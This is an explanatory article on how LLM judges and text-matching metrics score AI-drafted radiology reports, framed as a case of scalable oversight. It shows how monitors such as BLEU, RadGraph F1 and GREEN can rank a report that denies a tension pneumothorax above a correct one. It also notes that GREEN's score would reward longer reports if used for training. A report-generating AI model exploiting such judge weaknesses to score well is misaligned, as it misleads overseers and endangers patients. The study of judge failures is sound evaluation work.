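# Can automated judges oversee AI where subtle factual errors matter? Evidence from machine-written radiology reports

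## What radiology reports contain and how automated judges of them are tested

A radiology report records what a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, sees in an X-ray or another scan. Other doctors use it to decide whether to put in a chest drain, order a further scan or send the patient home. AI models can now draft these reports directly from the image, and at least one American hospital system has used such drafts in routine care. Anyone who builds or buys a drafting model needs to know how often its reports are wrong, and how badly. Radiologists don't have time to read them all, so other programs do much of the checking. These programs, called metrics, take the AI's report, usually along with one that a radiologist wrote for the same image, and return a score or an error count. A metric that uses a large language model to read the texts and name, count or grade the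 errors is called an LLM judge.

Automated judging of radiology reports is a small, concrete case of scalable oversight, the AI safety field's name for methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check themselves, often with the help of other AI systems. The judge must also be checked, and there is no obvious way to do that when the work is beyond human judgement. There are too many radiology reports for people to check them all, but a radiologist is able to assess each one, and so can mark the errors by hand in reports the judge has scored and see which ones it missed. The analogy is limited because most of these judges are given a radiologist's own report, which is close to an answer key, and an overseer of novel AI work would have nothing similar.

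### The parts of a report

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests a format for reports. The report first gives details of the patient and the examination, then the relevant clinical information, including the reason for the scan, such as "chest pain after a fall", which radiologists call the indication. The findings section describes what is visible in anatomical terms and compares it with earlier scans where useful. The impression gives the radiologist's conclusion, which is a diagnosis if possible or a list of possible diagnoses if not, and any recommended follow-up. A very brief report can omit the impression.

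Judges mostly assess units smaller than a section of the report. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) defines a finding as a single clinical observation, the smallest piece of a report that could have a consequence for the patient. "Small left pleural effusion" is a finding, and so is "no pneumothorax". Negative findings can matter as much as positive ones. If a doctor orders a scan because of a suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung), "no pulmonary embolism" answers the doctor's question, and a report that omits it has failed. On a scan for some other purpose, a similar negative might be merely routine.

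### How a model writes one

*Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a review by Tran, Pal and colleagues (2026), describes the two main parts of most report generators. An image encoder turns the picture into a long list of numbers that represent its features. A text decoder then writes the report piece by piece, choosing each piece based on those features and the text so far.

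*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a generator of this sort in live use across a 12-hospital system. The generator places the current X-ray and one earlier X-ray side by side in a single square image. Its decoder also receives the reason for the examination, the name of the procedure, the time since the earlier scan and the name of the radiologist who will sign the report. A draft took a median of three seconds. Companies are now developing commercial products. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had given Aidoc a breakthrough designation for a feature that drafts chest X-ray reports. Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).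 The designation speeds up review but is not an approval, and Harrison.ai's product remains for investigational use only.

Because the decoder learns from radiologists' past reports, its text sounds like a radiologist's whether or not it fits the image. Some of the text repeats patterns from those reports instead of describing the image. Corbière and colleagues found that Merlin, a model for CT scans, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the cases where the radiologist's report described a prostate.

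### What hand-checking costs

Radiologists have been short of time for years. Tran and colleagues found that between 2003 and 2016, the use of non-invasive imaging in the United States grew by 85% among people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, while the number of practising radiologists grew by 13%. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported a study in which the wait between an outpatient scan and its interpretation rose by 27% in 2024, and by 177% over the decade from 2014.

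Radiologists still have to verify and edit a machine-written draft before they sign it. In the hospital study by Huang and colleagues, they spent an average of 189 seconds documenting a report without a draft and 160 seconds with one. The second figure is a fair estimate of the time needed to check a draft properly, since it includes that work. The hospital system produced 299,164 X-ray studies in the roughly five months covered, so checking every draft once at 160 seconds each would take about 13,000 hours.

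In the clinic a radiologist does that reading anyway, but developers have no such reader and need the check repeated for every new version of a model. For *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), a study at the Mayo Clinic, nine radiologists examined the AI report and the original report for each of 600 scans. Three of them read each report, which made 3,600 readings to assess one system. For *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists covered only 97 scans but attached 24 separate labels to each report.

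Automated judges can compare radiology reports quickly and cheaply. The judge in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) costs less than three cents per hundred pairs of reports, not counting a preparatory step that runs on local hardware. Corbière and colleagues' judge is much more elaborate. It takes 7 to 13 seconds per pair of chest X-ray reports on two consumer graphics cards, or 0.6 seconds per pair when it processes many at once. They used it to compare 23 report generators on seven datasets, which would have taken radiologists too long to do by hand.

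### The reference-based test

Researchers have a standard way to test whether an automated judge is good. They start with a report that a radiologist wrote in the ordinary course of work, called the reference report, and treat it as correct. They pair it with a candidate report on the same image, usually written by an AI model. The judge compares the two and gives the candidate a score or an error count. Radiologists, working separately, compare the same two reports and mark the candidate's errors. The researchers repeat this for a few hundred candidates and calculate how closely the judge's results follow the radiologists'.

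*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation the standard validation, and most papers compute it on ReXVal, a set of 200 candidate reports whose errors six radiologists counted. Other sets have followed. The four that Corbière and colleagues used to test their judge contain 1,324 candidates in total.

The design depends on the accuracy of the reference report. If the radiologist overlooked a finding and the candidate report omits it too, comparing the two texts cannot reveal the miss, as Schwartz and colleagues point out. A candidate that does mention the finding loses marks for a correct observation. The radiologists in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* therefore looked at the images themselves and graded the original reports by the same rules as the AI's. A hospital that wants to check a new draft has no reference,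 because the model is drafting the report that a radiologist would otherwise have written.

### Two candidate reports

One invented case will serve to compare the judges. The patient is 75.

- **Reference:** "Large left pneumothorax with mediastinal shift. Moderate right pleural effusion. Mild aortic calcification."
- **Candidate A:** "Extensive air in the left pleural space, pushing the mediastinum to the right. Medium-sized fluid collection at the right base."
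- **Candidate B:** "No left pneumothorax or mediastinal shift. Moderate right pleural effusion. Mild aortic calcification."

A pneumothorax is air in the pleural space, the thin gap between the lung and the chest wall, and it can collapse the lung. The mediastinum is the middle of the chest, containing the heart and great vessels. When a large pneumothorax has pushed the mediastinum to one side, the trapped air may be under pressure and may be keeping blood from returning to the heart. Doctors call this a tension pneumothorax, and it can kill within minutes unless someone releases the air. A pleural effusion is fluid in the same space, which tends to collect at the base, or bottom, of the lung. It needs attention, but seldom within minutes. Aortic calcification is calcium in the wall of the body's main artery. It is common at age 75 and would rarely change a patient's care that day.

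Candidate A describes the emergency correctly in different words and also gets the effusion right, but it omits the calcification. Candidate B says there is no emergency, so a doctor who trusted it might leave the patient untreated. Yet B repeats eleven of the reference's thirteen words, while A repeats only three.

### Six types of error

The radiologists who marked ReXVal sorted every error into one of six types, and later researchers have largely kept the list.

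| Type of error | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported finding | No mention of pneumonia | "Right lower lobe pneumonia" |
| Omission | "Moderate right pleural effusion" | No mention of an effusion |
| Wrong location | "Left pneumothorax" | "Right pneumothorax" |
| Wrong severity | "Large pneumothorax" | "Small pneumothorax" |
| Invented comparison with an earlier scan | "Moderate effusion" | "Moderate effusion, larger than before" |
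| Omitted comparison with an earlier scan | "Moderate effusion, larger than before" | "Moderate effusion" |

Each error is also either clinically significant, meaning that it would change how doctors treat or follow up the patient, or insignificant, which makes twelve categories in all. LLM judges often use the same scheme. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reprints one such judge's prompt, which lists the six error types, with instructions to count significant and insignificant errors separately and to focus on the clinical findings, not the writing style.

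Applying the scheme to the example takes some judgement. Candidate A has one insignificant omission, the calcification. Candidate B's error is a flat denial, which has no separate category on the list. The nearest fit is a significant omission, which one radiologist might count once while another counts the pneumothorax and the shift separately. The harmless report and the dangerous one may well have the same total, one error each, and would then differ only in whether that error is counted as significant.

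### Kendall's tau

If a judge scores reports between 0 and 1 and a radiologist counts their errors, the two scales differ, so researchers usually compare how the two rank the reports. *ReEvalMed* (2025) describes validations that use Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers fit a straight line. Researchers in this field more commonly use Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties.

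The calculation goes through every possible pair of reports. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same report ahead, and discordant if they disagree about which is better. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and N pairs in all, the formula is

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where T₁ is the number of pairs that the first rater ties and T₂ the number that the second rater ties. The result runs from 1, for the same order throughout, through 0, for no relation, to −1, for the reverse order. Here is a case with four reports.

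| Report | Radiologists' error count | Judge's error count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |

Four reports make six pairs. The raters agree on the order of 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4. They disagree on 2 and 3, because the radiologists found more errors in report 3 and the judge found more in report 2. The radiologists found the same number of errors in 3 and 4, so that pair is a tie for them. So C is 4, D is 1, T₁ is 1 and T₂ is 0, and tau-b is 3 / √(5 × 6), or about 0.55. Many metrics give higher scores to better reports, so a good one has a negative raw tau against an error count, and most papers flip the sign.

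### What a high tau leaves open

Suppose the judge had counted 6, 7, 8 and 8 errors instead. Its order would match the radiologists' exactly and tau-b would be 1, although every count would be too high by four or five. Real judges have the same problem to a lesser degree. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents an LLM judge whose score reached a tau of 0.63 with radiologists' total error counts on ReXVal. Its counts of significant errors still differed from those of individual radiologists by an average of 1.02 per report. That is not much larger than the radiologists' average difference from one another, 0.83, but the judge's count for a particular report should not be taken as the true number.

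A high tau also doesn't mean that the judge caught the worst error. Suppose a judge ranks twenty reports, with no ties, and puts nineteen in the correct order but ranks the most dangerous one as the best. Only 19 of the 190 pairs are discordant, so tau is still 0.80. Corbière and colleagues report a similar tau, 0.79, for their own judge on ReXVal. Their judge may not have made such a mistake, but tau alone cannot rule it out.

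A judge and a radiologist may also each report one significant omission but be referring to different findings. Matching counts can't rule this out, and the radiologists who marked ReXVal recorded only how many errors of each type they saw, without explanations, a weakness that *ReEvalMed* criticises.

Many papers pool candidate reports from all patients when ranking them. A long report on a very sick patient has more room for error than a short one on a healthy patient, and Schwartz and colleagues found that on ReXVal, report length alone has a tau of 0.546 with the radiologists' error counts. Length therefore does as well as the judge in the table above. Comparing only candidates for the same image addresses this problem, and *RadEval* (2025) gives results with and without pooling.

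Tau on total errors can also miss a serious mistake. If the radiologists log one error each for candidates A and B, the pair is a tie and adds nothing to C or D. A judge could then rank B, which denies a collapsed lung, above A without changing its tau. Ranking by significant errors fixes this, since A has none and B has at least one, but it gives a less reliable standard. When two radiologists independently marked the same chest and abdomen CT reports for Corbière and colleagues, their agreement with each other (inter-expert agreement) was a tau of 0.69 on total errors and only 0.40 on significant ones.

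## ReXVal: six radiologists compared with word-matching and label-matching scores

*Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) provides the 200 marked reports that most later researchers have used to test their judges. The team collected the marks to study how closely four metrics followed radiologists' judgement. They posted the study as a preprint in 2022 and published it in the journal *Patterns* in August 2023. Two of the metrics, BLEU and BERTScore, came from general language research and compare the wording of two reports. The other two, CheXbert and RadGraph F1, extract medical content from each report and compare that.

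### BLEU and BERTScore

Researchers designed BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) for machine translation, where a good translation tends to share words and phrases with a human one. In its simplest form, the score is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference. A word that appears twice in the candidate but once in the reference counts once. In the example of the 75-year-old patient, candidate B, which denies the pneumothorax, scores about 0.85 because 11 of its 13 words are in the reference. Candidate A, which describes the emergency correctly, scores 0.15 because only three of its 20 words count: "left", "pleural" and "right".

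The ReXVal team used BLEU-2, which also looks at pairs of neighbouring words:

BLEU-2 = b × √(p₁ × p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ is the share of word pairs that match, and b is a penalty that applies only if the candidate is shorter than the reference. If we ignore punctuation, nine of B's twelve word pairs match the reference, so its BLEU-2 is √(0.85 × 0.75), or about 0.80. None of A's pairs match, so its score is 0.

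A negation is only one word, so it barely changes the BLEU score. *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "there is a focal lesion" and "there is no focal lesion", which share four of their five words.

BERTScore gives some credit for synonyms. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, and words with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The metric matches each word of the candidate with the most similar word of the reference and averages the similarities. It then matches each word of the reference with the candidate in the same way and combines the two averages. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review, gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which could score high on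 BERTScore and low on BLEU. It also warns that BERTScore may reward plausible but wrong statements.

Candidate A would do better on BERTScore than on BLEU, since "fluid collection" is close in meaning to "effusion". B would probably still score higher than A, because eleven of its words have exact counterparts in the reference and the word "no" contributes little to the average. The exact scores depend on which language model supplies the embeddings, and the ReXVal team used a small one trained on general text.

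### CheXbert and RadGraph F1

CheXbert is a language model that reads a chest X-ray report and fills in 14 labels, 13 for common conditions and one for "no finding". Suppose each label is 1 if the report asserts the condition and 0 if not. The score is then the cosine similarity of the two reports' lists of labels, which is the number of labels set to 1 in both reports divided by the square root of the product of the number set to 1 in each. The reference has two labels set to 1, pneumothorax and pleural effusion. B has only the effusion, so it scores 1/√2, or about 0.71. A scores 1 if CheXbert recognises "air in the left pleural space" as a pneumothorax and the fluid as an effusion. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for report generators, describes the metric this way, but Yu and colleagues describe it on their dataset page as a comparison of CheXbert's internal embeddings, which would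 give different figures.

CheXbert therefore has a fair chance of ranking A above B, but it discards a lot of detail. It has no label for aortic calcification, so A isn't penalised for omitting it. The labels also don't record side or size, so "small right pneumothorax" would match "large left pneumothorax" perfectly. Many papers use CheXbert to report an F1 score (which balances missed labels against wrongly added ones) instead of a cosine. Tran and colleagues note that some of these scores cover only five conditions: atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), oedema and pleural effusion. B would get a perfect score on that version because pneumothorax isn't one of the five.

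The team added its own metric, RadGraph F1. It uses RadGraph, a program that turns a report into a network. The nodes are entities (anatomical terms and observations), and each observation is labelled present, absent or uncertain. The edges are relations between entities, such as the link from "effusion" to "pleural". *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the calculation. Entities match if they have the same wording and label, and relations match if they have the same type and the entities at both ends match. The metric is the average of two F1 scores, one for entities and one for relations. Each F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of items in both reports.

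If every content word counts as an entity, the reference has 12 entities and B has 11. Nine of B's match, but "pneumothorax" and "shift" do not, because RadGraph should label them absent in B and present in the reference. B's entity F1 is therefore 2 × 9 / (12 + 11), or 0.78. A has 13 entities, of which three match, and scores 0.24. B's denial of both findings loses it only two matches, while A loses far more by using synonyms. Including relations wouldn't reverse the order, since none of A's match.

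| Score for the example | Candidate A (correct) | Candidate B (dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words in the reference | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| BLEU-2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| CheXbert labels | 1.00 at best | 0.71 |
| RadGraph entities | 0.24 | 0.78 |

RadGraph also makes mistakes when it extracts entities and relations. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* puts the extractor's F1 at roughly 0.73 to 0.82 on reports held back from training. An accurate candidate report worded differently from the reference will usually score well below 1.

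### Fifty X-rays and 200 candidates

The team drew 50 studies at random from the test set of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,835 chest X-ray studies from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used only the impressions. For each of the 50 reference impressions, they searched the impressions of about 185,000 other studies and took the top-scoring one on each of four metrics (BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert and RadGraph F1). Every candidate was therefore written by a radiologist about a different X-ray, usually of a different patient.

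In one case, the reference described low volumes in both lungs, crowded markings around the airways and vessels, and atelectasis at both lung bases. The impression with the highest BERTScore left out only the crowding, while the one with the highest RadGraph F1 included only the low volumes.

Six board-certified radiologists saw each reference with its four candidates in random order, without knowing where the candidates came from. They counted each candidate's errors by type and clinical significance. All six were co-investigators on the study, but the blinding should have kept them from favouring any one metric.

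Yu and colleagues give two reasons for using retrieved reports. When a candidate is close to the reference, a radiologist can pinpoint separate errors, which is hard when the two texts have little in common. Each candidate is also the best match in a very large collection according to one metric, so any serious error in it is one that the metric did not penalise enough.

### Agreement with the radiologists

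The team averaged the six radiologists' counts for each candidate and calculated Kendall's tau-b between these averages and each metric's score. The published results differ from the preprint's and include figures for 40 pairs that the team held back when fitting RadCliQ, a combined metric. Huang, Banerjee and colleagues reprint these figures. Ostmeier and colleagues later recalculated most of the correlations on all 200 pairs. In the table, a higher tau always means closer agreement.

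| Metric | Preprint, total errors | Preprint, significant errors | Published version, 40 held-out pairs | Ostmeier and colleagues, 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.459 | 0.445 | 0.414 | 0.35 |
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.505 | 0.49 |
| CheXbert | 0.457 | 0.418 | 0.537 | – |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 | 0.528 | 0.57 |
| RadCliQ | 0.522 | – | 0.615 | 0.61 |

BERTScore had the highest tau of the four single metrics in the preprint. Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2023) report in *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation* that RadGraph F1 ranked first in the published version, followed by BERTScore, BLEU and CheXbert. On the 40 held-out pairs alone, CheXbert ranks first.

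None of these rankings is certain. The 95% confidence interval for CheXbert on the held-out pairs runs from 0.330 to 0.717, and BLEU's runs from 0.156 to 0.635. The preprint's intervals were about 0.006 wide, far too narrow for 50 studies. For BERTScore on the same 200 pairs, Ostmeier and colleagues give an interval from 0.40 to 0.56. Software details also matter, and published figures can be inconsistent. Ostmeier and colleagues give RadGraph's tau as 0.57 in their table and 0.47 in their text.

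BLEU's low tau is the most consistent result. It is the lowest in both of the later columns, and *ReFINE* (2024) found a similar result on ReXVal, with 0.345 for BLEU-4, a stricter version that counts sequences of up to four words, and 0.507 for BERTScore.

With no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that a metric orders three out of four pairs of reports as the radiologists did and reverses the fourth. Some of this disagreement arises because the radiologists often gave the same report different error counts. Still, Schwartz and colleagues found a tau of 0.546 for report length alone, which is higher than any in the preprint, so a metric at this level could be measuring little more than length.

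### The errors each metric let through

The counts by error type are more informative because they relate to how each metric works. The candidate reports BLEU selected contained an average of 0.81 unsupported findings, compared with 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.43 for RadGraph. Most of the unsupported findings in BLEU's selections were clinically significant (0.61 per report, compared with 0.36 for BERTScore and 0.30 for RadGraph). BLEU probably selected reports with more unsupported findings because an extra clause such as "possible pneumonia" lowers its score only slightly if the surrounding sentences match.

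The reports CheXbert selected averaged 0.23 findings in the wrong place, about twice the 0.11 for BLEU's selections. Counting only significant errors, the averages were 0.19 and 0.09. This difference is to be expected, because CheXbert's labels don't distinguish left from right. BLEU compares the words "left" and "right", although it gives them no special weight.

For the other four error types, the differences between metrics were too small to distinguish from chance. The statistical test treated six radiologists' error counts for one report as six independent observations, which gave 300 data points per metric from only 50 reports. The two differences it did find are believable because they fit the design of the metrics, but they are probably less certain than the test result suggests.

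### BERTScore and the random reports

The preprint also included a simple check of the scores, using five report generators from the research literature. The baseline was a random report from the training set for each X-ray. Reports generated from the image should score higher than reports about unrelated patients. BLEU and RadGraph F1 ranked all five generators above this baseline. BERTScore and CheXbert failed to do so, even though BERTScore had agreed best with the radiologists in the same preprint.

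The two tests used very different reports. The candidates that BLEU retrieved for the radiologists had an average BLEU score of 0.566, while the best of the five generators averaged 0.087. BERTScore's agreement with radiologists was measured on near-matches, where small differences in similarity often correspond to a missing or added finding. Among poor reports, the same differences may mostly reflect phrasing. The team also noted that a generator can word the same observation in many ways, and that it works only from the image, which may not correspond exactly to what the radiologist wrote. Random reports also have an advantage here because they are real radiologists' prose from the same hospital, which a measure of general similarity probably rewards.

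The check rests on the reasonable assumption that the five generators' reports were better than random ones, which no radiologist confirmed. If the assumption holds, the choice of judge depends on how good the reports are. A developer with a weak model could have picked BERTScore because of its tau and then been unable to distinguish the model's reports from random ones.

### RadCliQ

The team responded by combining the two metrics that had passed the check. RadCliQ (Radiology Report Clinical Quality) is a linear regression that predicts how many errors radiologists would count in a report. In the preprint the fitted equation was

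predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

with both scores rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A report with average scores on both gets a prediction of 1.64 errors, and one that is a standard deviation above average on both gets 0.56. The equation accounted for 42% of the variation in the radiologists' counts.

RadCliQ's tau of 0.522 in the preprint was a little higher than any single metric's, but the team calculated it on the same 200 reports they used to fit the equation, which inflates the result. The published version included a fairer test on 40 held-out pairs. RadCliQ again scored highest, at 0.615, but its interval of 0.450 to 0.749 overlaps all the others. Ostmeier and colleagues' figure of 0.61 is weaker support because their 200 pairs include the ones used to fit RadCliQ.

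In May 2023, the research group updated its code to a new version, RadCliQ-v1 (rajpurkarlab, 2023). According to *ReXrank*, this version combines all four metrics.

Regression can reweight the scores but cannot add information they lack. BLEU and RadGraph F1 both rank the dangerous candidate B above A, so the original RadCliQ must too. The newer version gives some weight to CheXbert, which favors A, but perhaps not enough to reverse the ranking. The original RadCliQ was also fitted to total error counts, which count a missed tension pneumothorax the same as a missed calcification.

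Lower RadCliQ-v1 scores are better, so *ReXrank* takes the reciprocal of each model's average score to make higher better, as with the other metrics. This preserves the ranking only while the averages are positive. Huang, Banerjee and colleagues recorded RadCliQ averages of about −1.2 for reports that a language model had edited to agree closely with the reference. The reciprocal is also negative, which would place these nearly perfect reports below every model with a positive average.

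### How far the results carry over to AI reports

A search program selected all 200 candidates from existing reports, and no AI model wrote any of them. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?* nevertheless describes them as AI-generated, and the dataset page calls them "generated". Their faults are those of a competent report attached to the wrong X-ray. Reports from a language model can also contradict themselves or repeat a finding, and ReXVal offers little evidence on whether a metric would detect those faults. Yu and colleagues caution that the set may not represent generated reports that differ greatly from the reference.

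Some evidence suggests that this matters. Calamida and colleagues had two radiologists mark errors in 100 reports from a real generator, and RadCliQ's Spearman rank correlation with the total error counts was only 0.33. Like tau, Spearman's correlation runs from −1 to 1.

The sample is also narrow. The 200 candidates share 50 references from a single hospital, so they are far from 200 independent cases. Because the team used only impressions, the results provide little evidence about the more detailed findings section, which has more room for mistakes about position or size.

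Developers still publish these scores. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares chest X-ray models on BLEU, CheXbert, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ-v1, and on its own measures, which are meant to track clinical accuracy. The highest RadGraph F1 in that comparison is 0.238, and *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* gives 0.15 to 0.49 as the usual range for current systems. The reports retrieved using RadGraph F1 in the 2022 study averaged higher, at 0.677.

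## GREEN: a language model that counts the errors in a report

BLEU and RadGraph F1 give a higher score to the dangerous candidate B because neither treats "air in the left pleural space" and "pneumothorax" as equivalent. A large language model usually does. In 2024 several research groups stopped matching text and instead gave both reports to such a model with instructions to find the errors. Ostmeier and colleagues at Stanford University built GREEN (Generative Radiology Report Evaluation and Error Notation) this way. GREEN outputs a sentence explaining each error, which a developer can check, while RadCliQ returns only a number.

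The team had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, label a large set of report pairs, then trained a small open model to produce the same labels. Using GPT-4 itself as the judge would have been simplest, but hospitals typically have to remove identifying details and get approval from an ethics board before sending reports to a commercial service. They can run the small model on their own computers.

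### The prompt

GPT-4 received the two reports, the six error types from ReXVal and a format for its answer. It had to write a short explanation, then list the clinically significant errors by type, the insignificant errors by type, and the "matched findings", which are the findings on which the two reports agree. The prompt doesn't define "clinically significant" or give the patient's age or the reason for the scan, so GPT-4 had to decide from the two texts alone whether an error mattered.

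The prompt includes the instruction "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports." Taken literally, this rules out the first two error types on the list, omissions and unsupported findings, because they appear in only one report. GREEN does report both types, so GPT-4 can't have followed the instruction strictly, but the instruction may have made those labels less consistent.

Ostmeier and colleagues print one of GPT-4's answers as a sample of the training data. The reference report describes "faint infiltrates" (hazy patches in the lung) in the "upper middle right field", while the candidate report describes "subpleural infiltrates" in the "upper dorsal right field". GPT-4 recorded one significant error, the change from "middle" to "dorsal" (towards the back), but missed the change from "faint" to "subpleural" (next to the lung's lining). It also counted three matched findings,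 one of which was the phrase "No other notable findings". A small model trained on labels like this one will also learn to miss such errors.

### The 100,000 pairs

The reports came from six public collections of chest X-rays. The team paired each reference with a candidate in one of five ways, with 20,000 pairs for each:

- a different report chosen at random
- the reference itself, with some sentences removed and the rest shuffled
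- a report that an AI model generated from the reference's X-ray
- the most similar other report according to BERTScore
- the reference with single terms changed, so that a finding appears, disappears or changes its size, severity or location

The candidates therefore range from near copies to unrelated texts, and only a fifth are AI-written reports, the kind GREEN is meant to judge. Yu and colleagues also used the BERTScore method to choose a quarter of the ReXVal candidates, so ReXVal is fairly similar to GREEN's training data.

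The team held out 10,000 pairs for testing. GPT-4 found an average of 3.1 significant errors and 0.15 insignificant ones per pair, so it called about 95% of all errors significant. GREEN had few examples of insignificant errors to learn from.

### The small model

The team started from three open models, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Phi-2, the largest of which have about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also trained versions of LLaMA-2 and Phi-2 further on radiology reports, hospital discharge summaries and medical papers. It then trained all five models to reproduce GPT-4's answers.

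The radiology version of Phi-2 came closest to GPT-4. Its counts of significant errors differed from GPT-4's by an average of 0.63 per pair, compared with 0.70 for the radiology version of LLaMA-2. But LLaMA-2 was closer to the ReXVal radiologists, with an average difference of 1.54, compared with 2.08 for Phi-2. The team chose LLaMA-2 partly because of this result, so it used ReXVal both to help select the judge and to validate it. With only five models to choose from, this probably inflated the results only slightly.

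GREEN takes 3.75 seconds per pair on one data-centre graphics card, or about one second when it processes four pairs together. GPT-4 took up to 22 seconds.

GREEN is less accurate on other types of scan. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, which averaged 9.19 significant errors each, its count was off by 5.31 on average. Further training on 50,000 pairs of X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound reports reduced this to 3.12, about a third of the number of errors.

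### From counts to a score

A short program reads the counts in GREEN's answer and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

Insignificant errors have no effect, and a report with no matched findings scores 0.

In the example of the 75-year-old patient, we can count the pneumothorax and the shift it causes as one finding. Candidate A matches the reference on the pneumothorax and the effusion. It omits the aortic calcification, but that error is insignificant, so A scores 2/2, or 1.0. Candidate B matches on the effusion and the calcification but makes one significant error, stating that there is no pneumothorax, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67. If GREEN counts the shift as a separate finding, B has two significant errors and scores 2/4, or 0.5.

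GREEN thus ranks the two reports correctly, but B loses only a third of the score for denying an emergency, the same as it would for any other significant error. A later judge, CRIMSON, is designed to correct this weakness by weighting errors by how dangerous they are.

The penalty also shrinks as a report gets longer. Suppose the reference and B both went on to list eight routine normal findings, such as a normal-sized heart. B would then have ten matches and one error, for a score of 0.91. Training a model on this score would therefore encourage longer reports.

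### Agreement with the ReXVal radiologists

As a score, GREEN was only modestly better than the methods it was meant to replace. Its tau was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69). Ostmeier and colleagues call this significantly better than RadGraph F1, but they report two figures for RadGraph, and the claim holds only for the lower one, 0.47. At the higher one, 0.57, the intervals overlap. ROUGE-L, another word-matching metric, reached 0.56 on the same reports.

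GREEN's raw error count, which includes both significant and insignificant errors, did much better. Its tau was 0.79, the same as for GPT-4's total. One reason is that the radiologists' figure is also a plain total, whereas the GREEN score ignores insignificant errors and depends on the number of matched findings. Report length may be another reason, since longer reports tend to contain more errors. The score partly cancels this effect because longer reports usually have more matched findings too.

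To claim that a judge is as good as an expert, one needs to know how well the experts agree with each other. Ostmeier and colleagues give several figures, which measure different things:

- A tau of 0.81 is the inter-expert agreement on total error counts. It is the right comparison for GREEN's 0.79, and the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.
- Two ranges of tau, 0.41 to 0.60 and 0.48 to 0.64, come from a chart of agreement on finer counts, broken down by type of error. Agreement on these is lower, partly because the numbers are small and a single extra error can change the order.
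- The figure of 0.83 is an average difference in counts of significant errors, not a correlation.

The team describes the GREEN score's tau of 0.63 as competitive with the range from 0.48 to 0.64, but that range is for separate types of error, while the score's tau is for total counts. The score is well below the radiologists' 0.81 for totals, and only the raw error count comes close to it.

### Differences in the counts

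The table below breaks down the differences in significant errors by radiologist. The middle column gives each radiologist's average difference from the other five, and the right-hand column gives the difference from GREEN. The radiologists are numbered as in the dataset.

| Radiologist | Average difference from the other five | Difference from GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.49 |
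| 2 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.83 | 1.03 |

Ostmeier and colleagues give GREEN's average as 1.02 in their text and describe it as within the boundaries of the differences among radiologists, which is true only in a weak sense. GREEN is about as far from the panel as radiologist 5, who differed most from the others, and farther than the remaining five. The experts' averages have a standard deviation of 0.13, so GREEN is more than one standard deviation above their mean.

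These numbers also conflict with the 1.54 the team used when choosing the model, which was supposed to be GREEN's distance from the average radiologist. That distance can't be larger than GREEN's average distance from the individual radiologists, so the two figures must come from different calculations.

GREEN's results are weaker for individual types of error. Its count of significant unsupported findings matched the average radiologist's in only 34% of reports, and its count of significant omissions in 38%. Its counts for the other four types matched more often, in 54% to 68% of reports, probably because those errors are rarer and a judge that answers "none" is often right. For findings in the wrong place, GREEN's count was off by an average of 0.21 per report, while the six radiologists were off by 0.13 to 0.16. This type includes confusing left with right, which could lead a doctor to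 put a chest drain in the wrong side.

### The preference test

The team also tested GREEN against radiologists' overall judgement. Two radiologists, one with more than 5 years of experience and the other with more than 25, looked at 100 X-rays. For each X-ray, they read two reports by the same AI model, chose the better one and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The team dropped the cases where the radiologists disagreed, then checked how often each automatic method favoured the report they had both chosen.

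| Method | Agreement with the radiologists' choice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN score | 62% | 49–75% |
| GREEN error count | 57% | 43–70% |
| GREEN's formula with GPT-4's counts | 68% | 55–79% |
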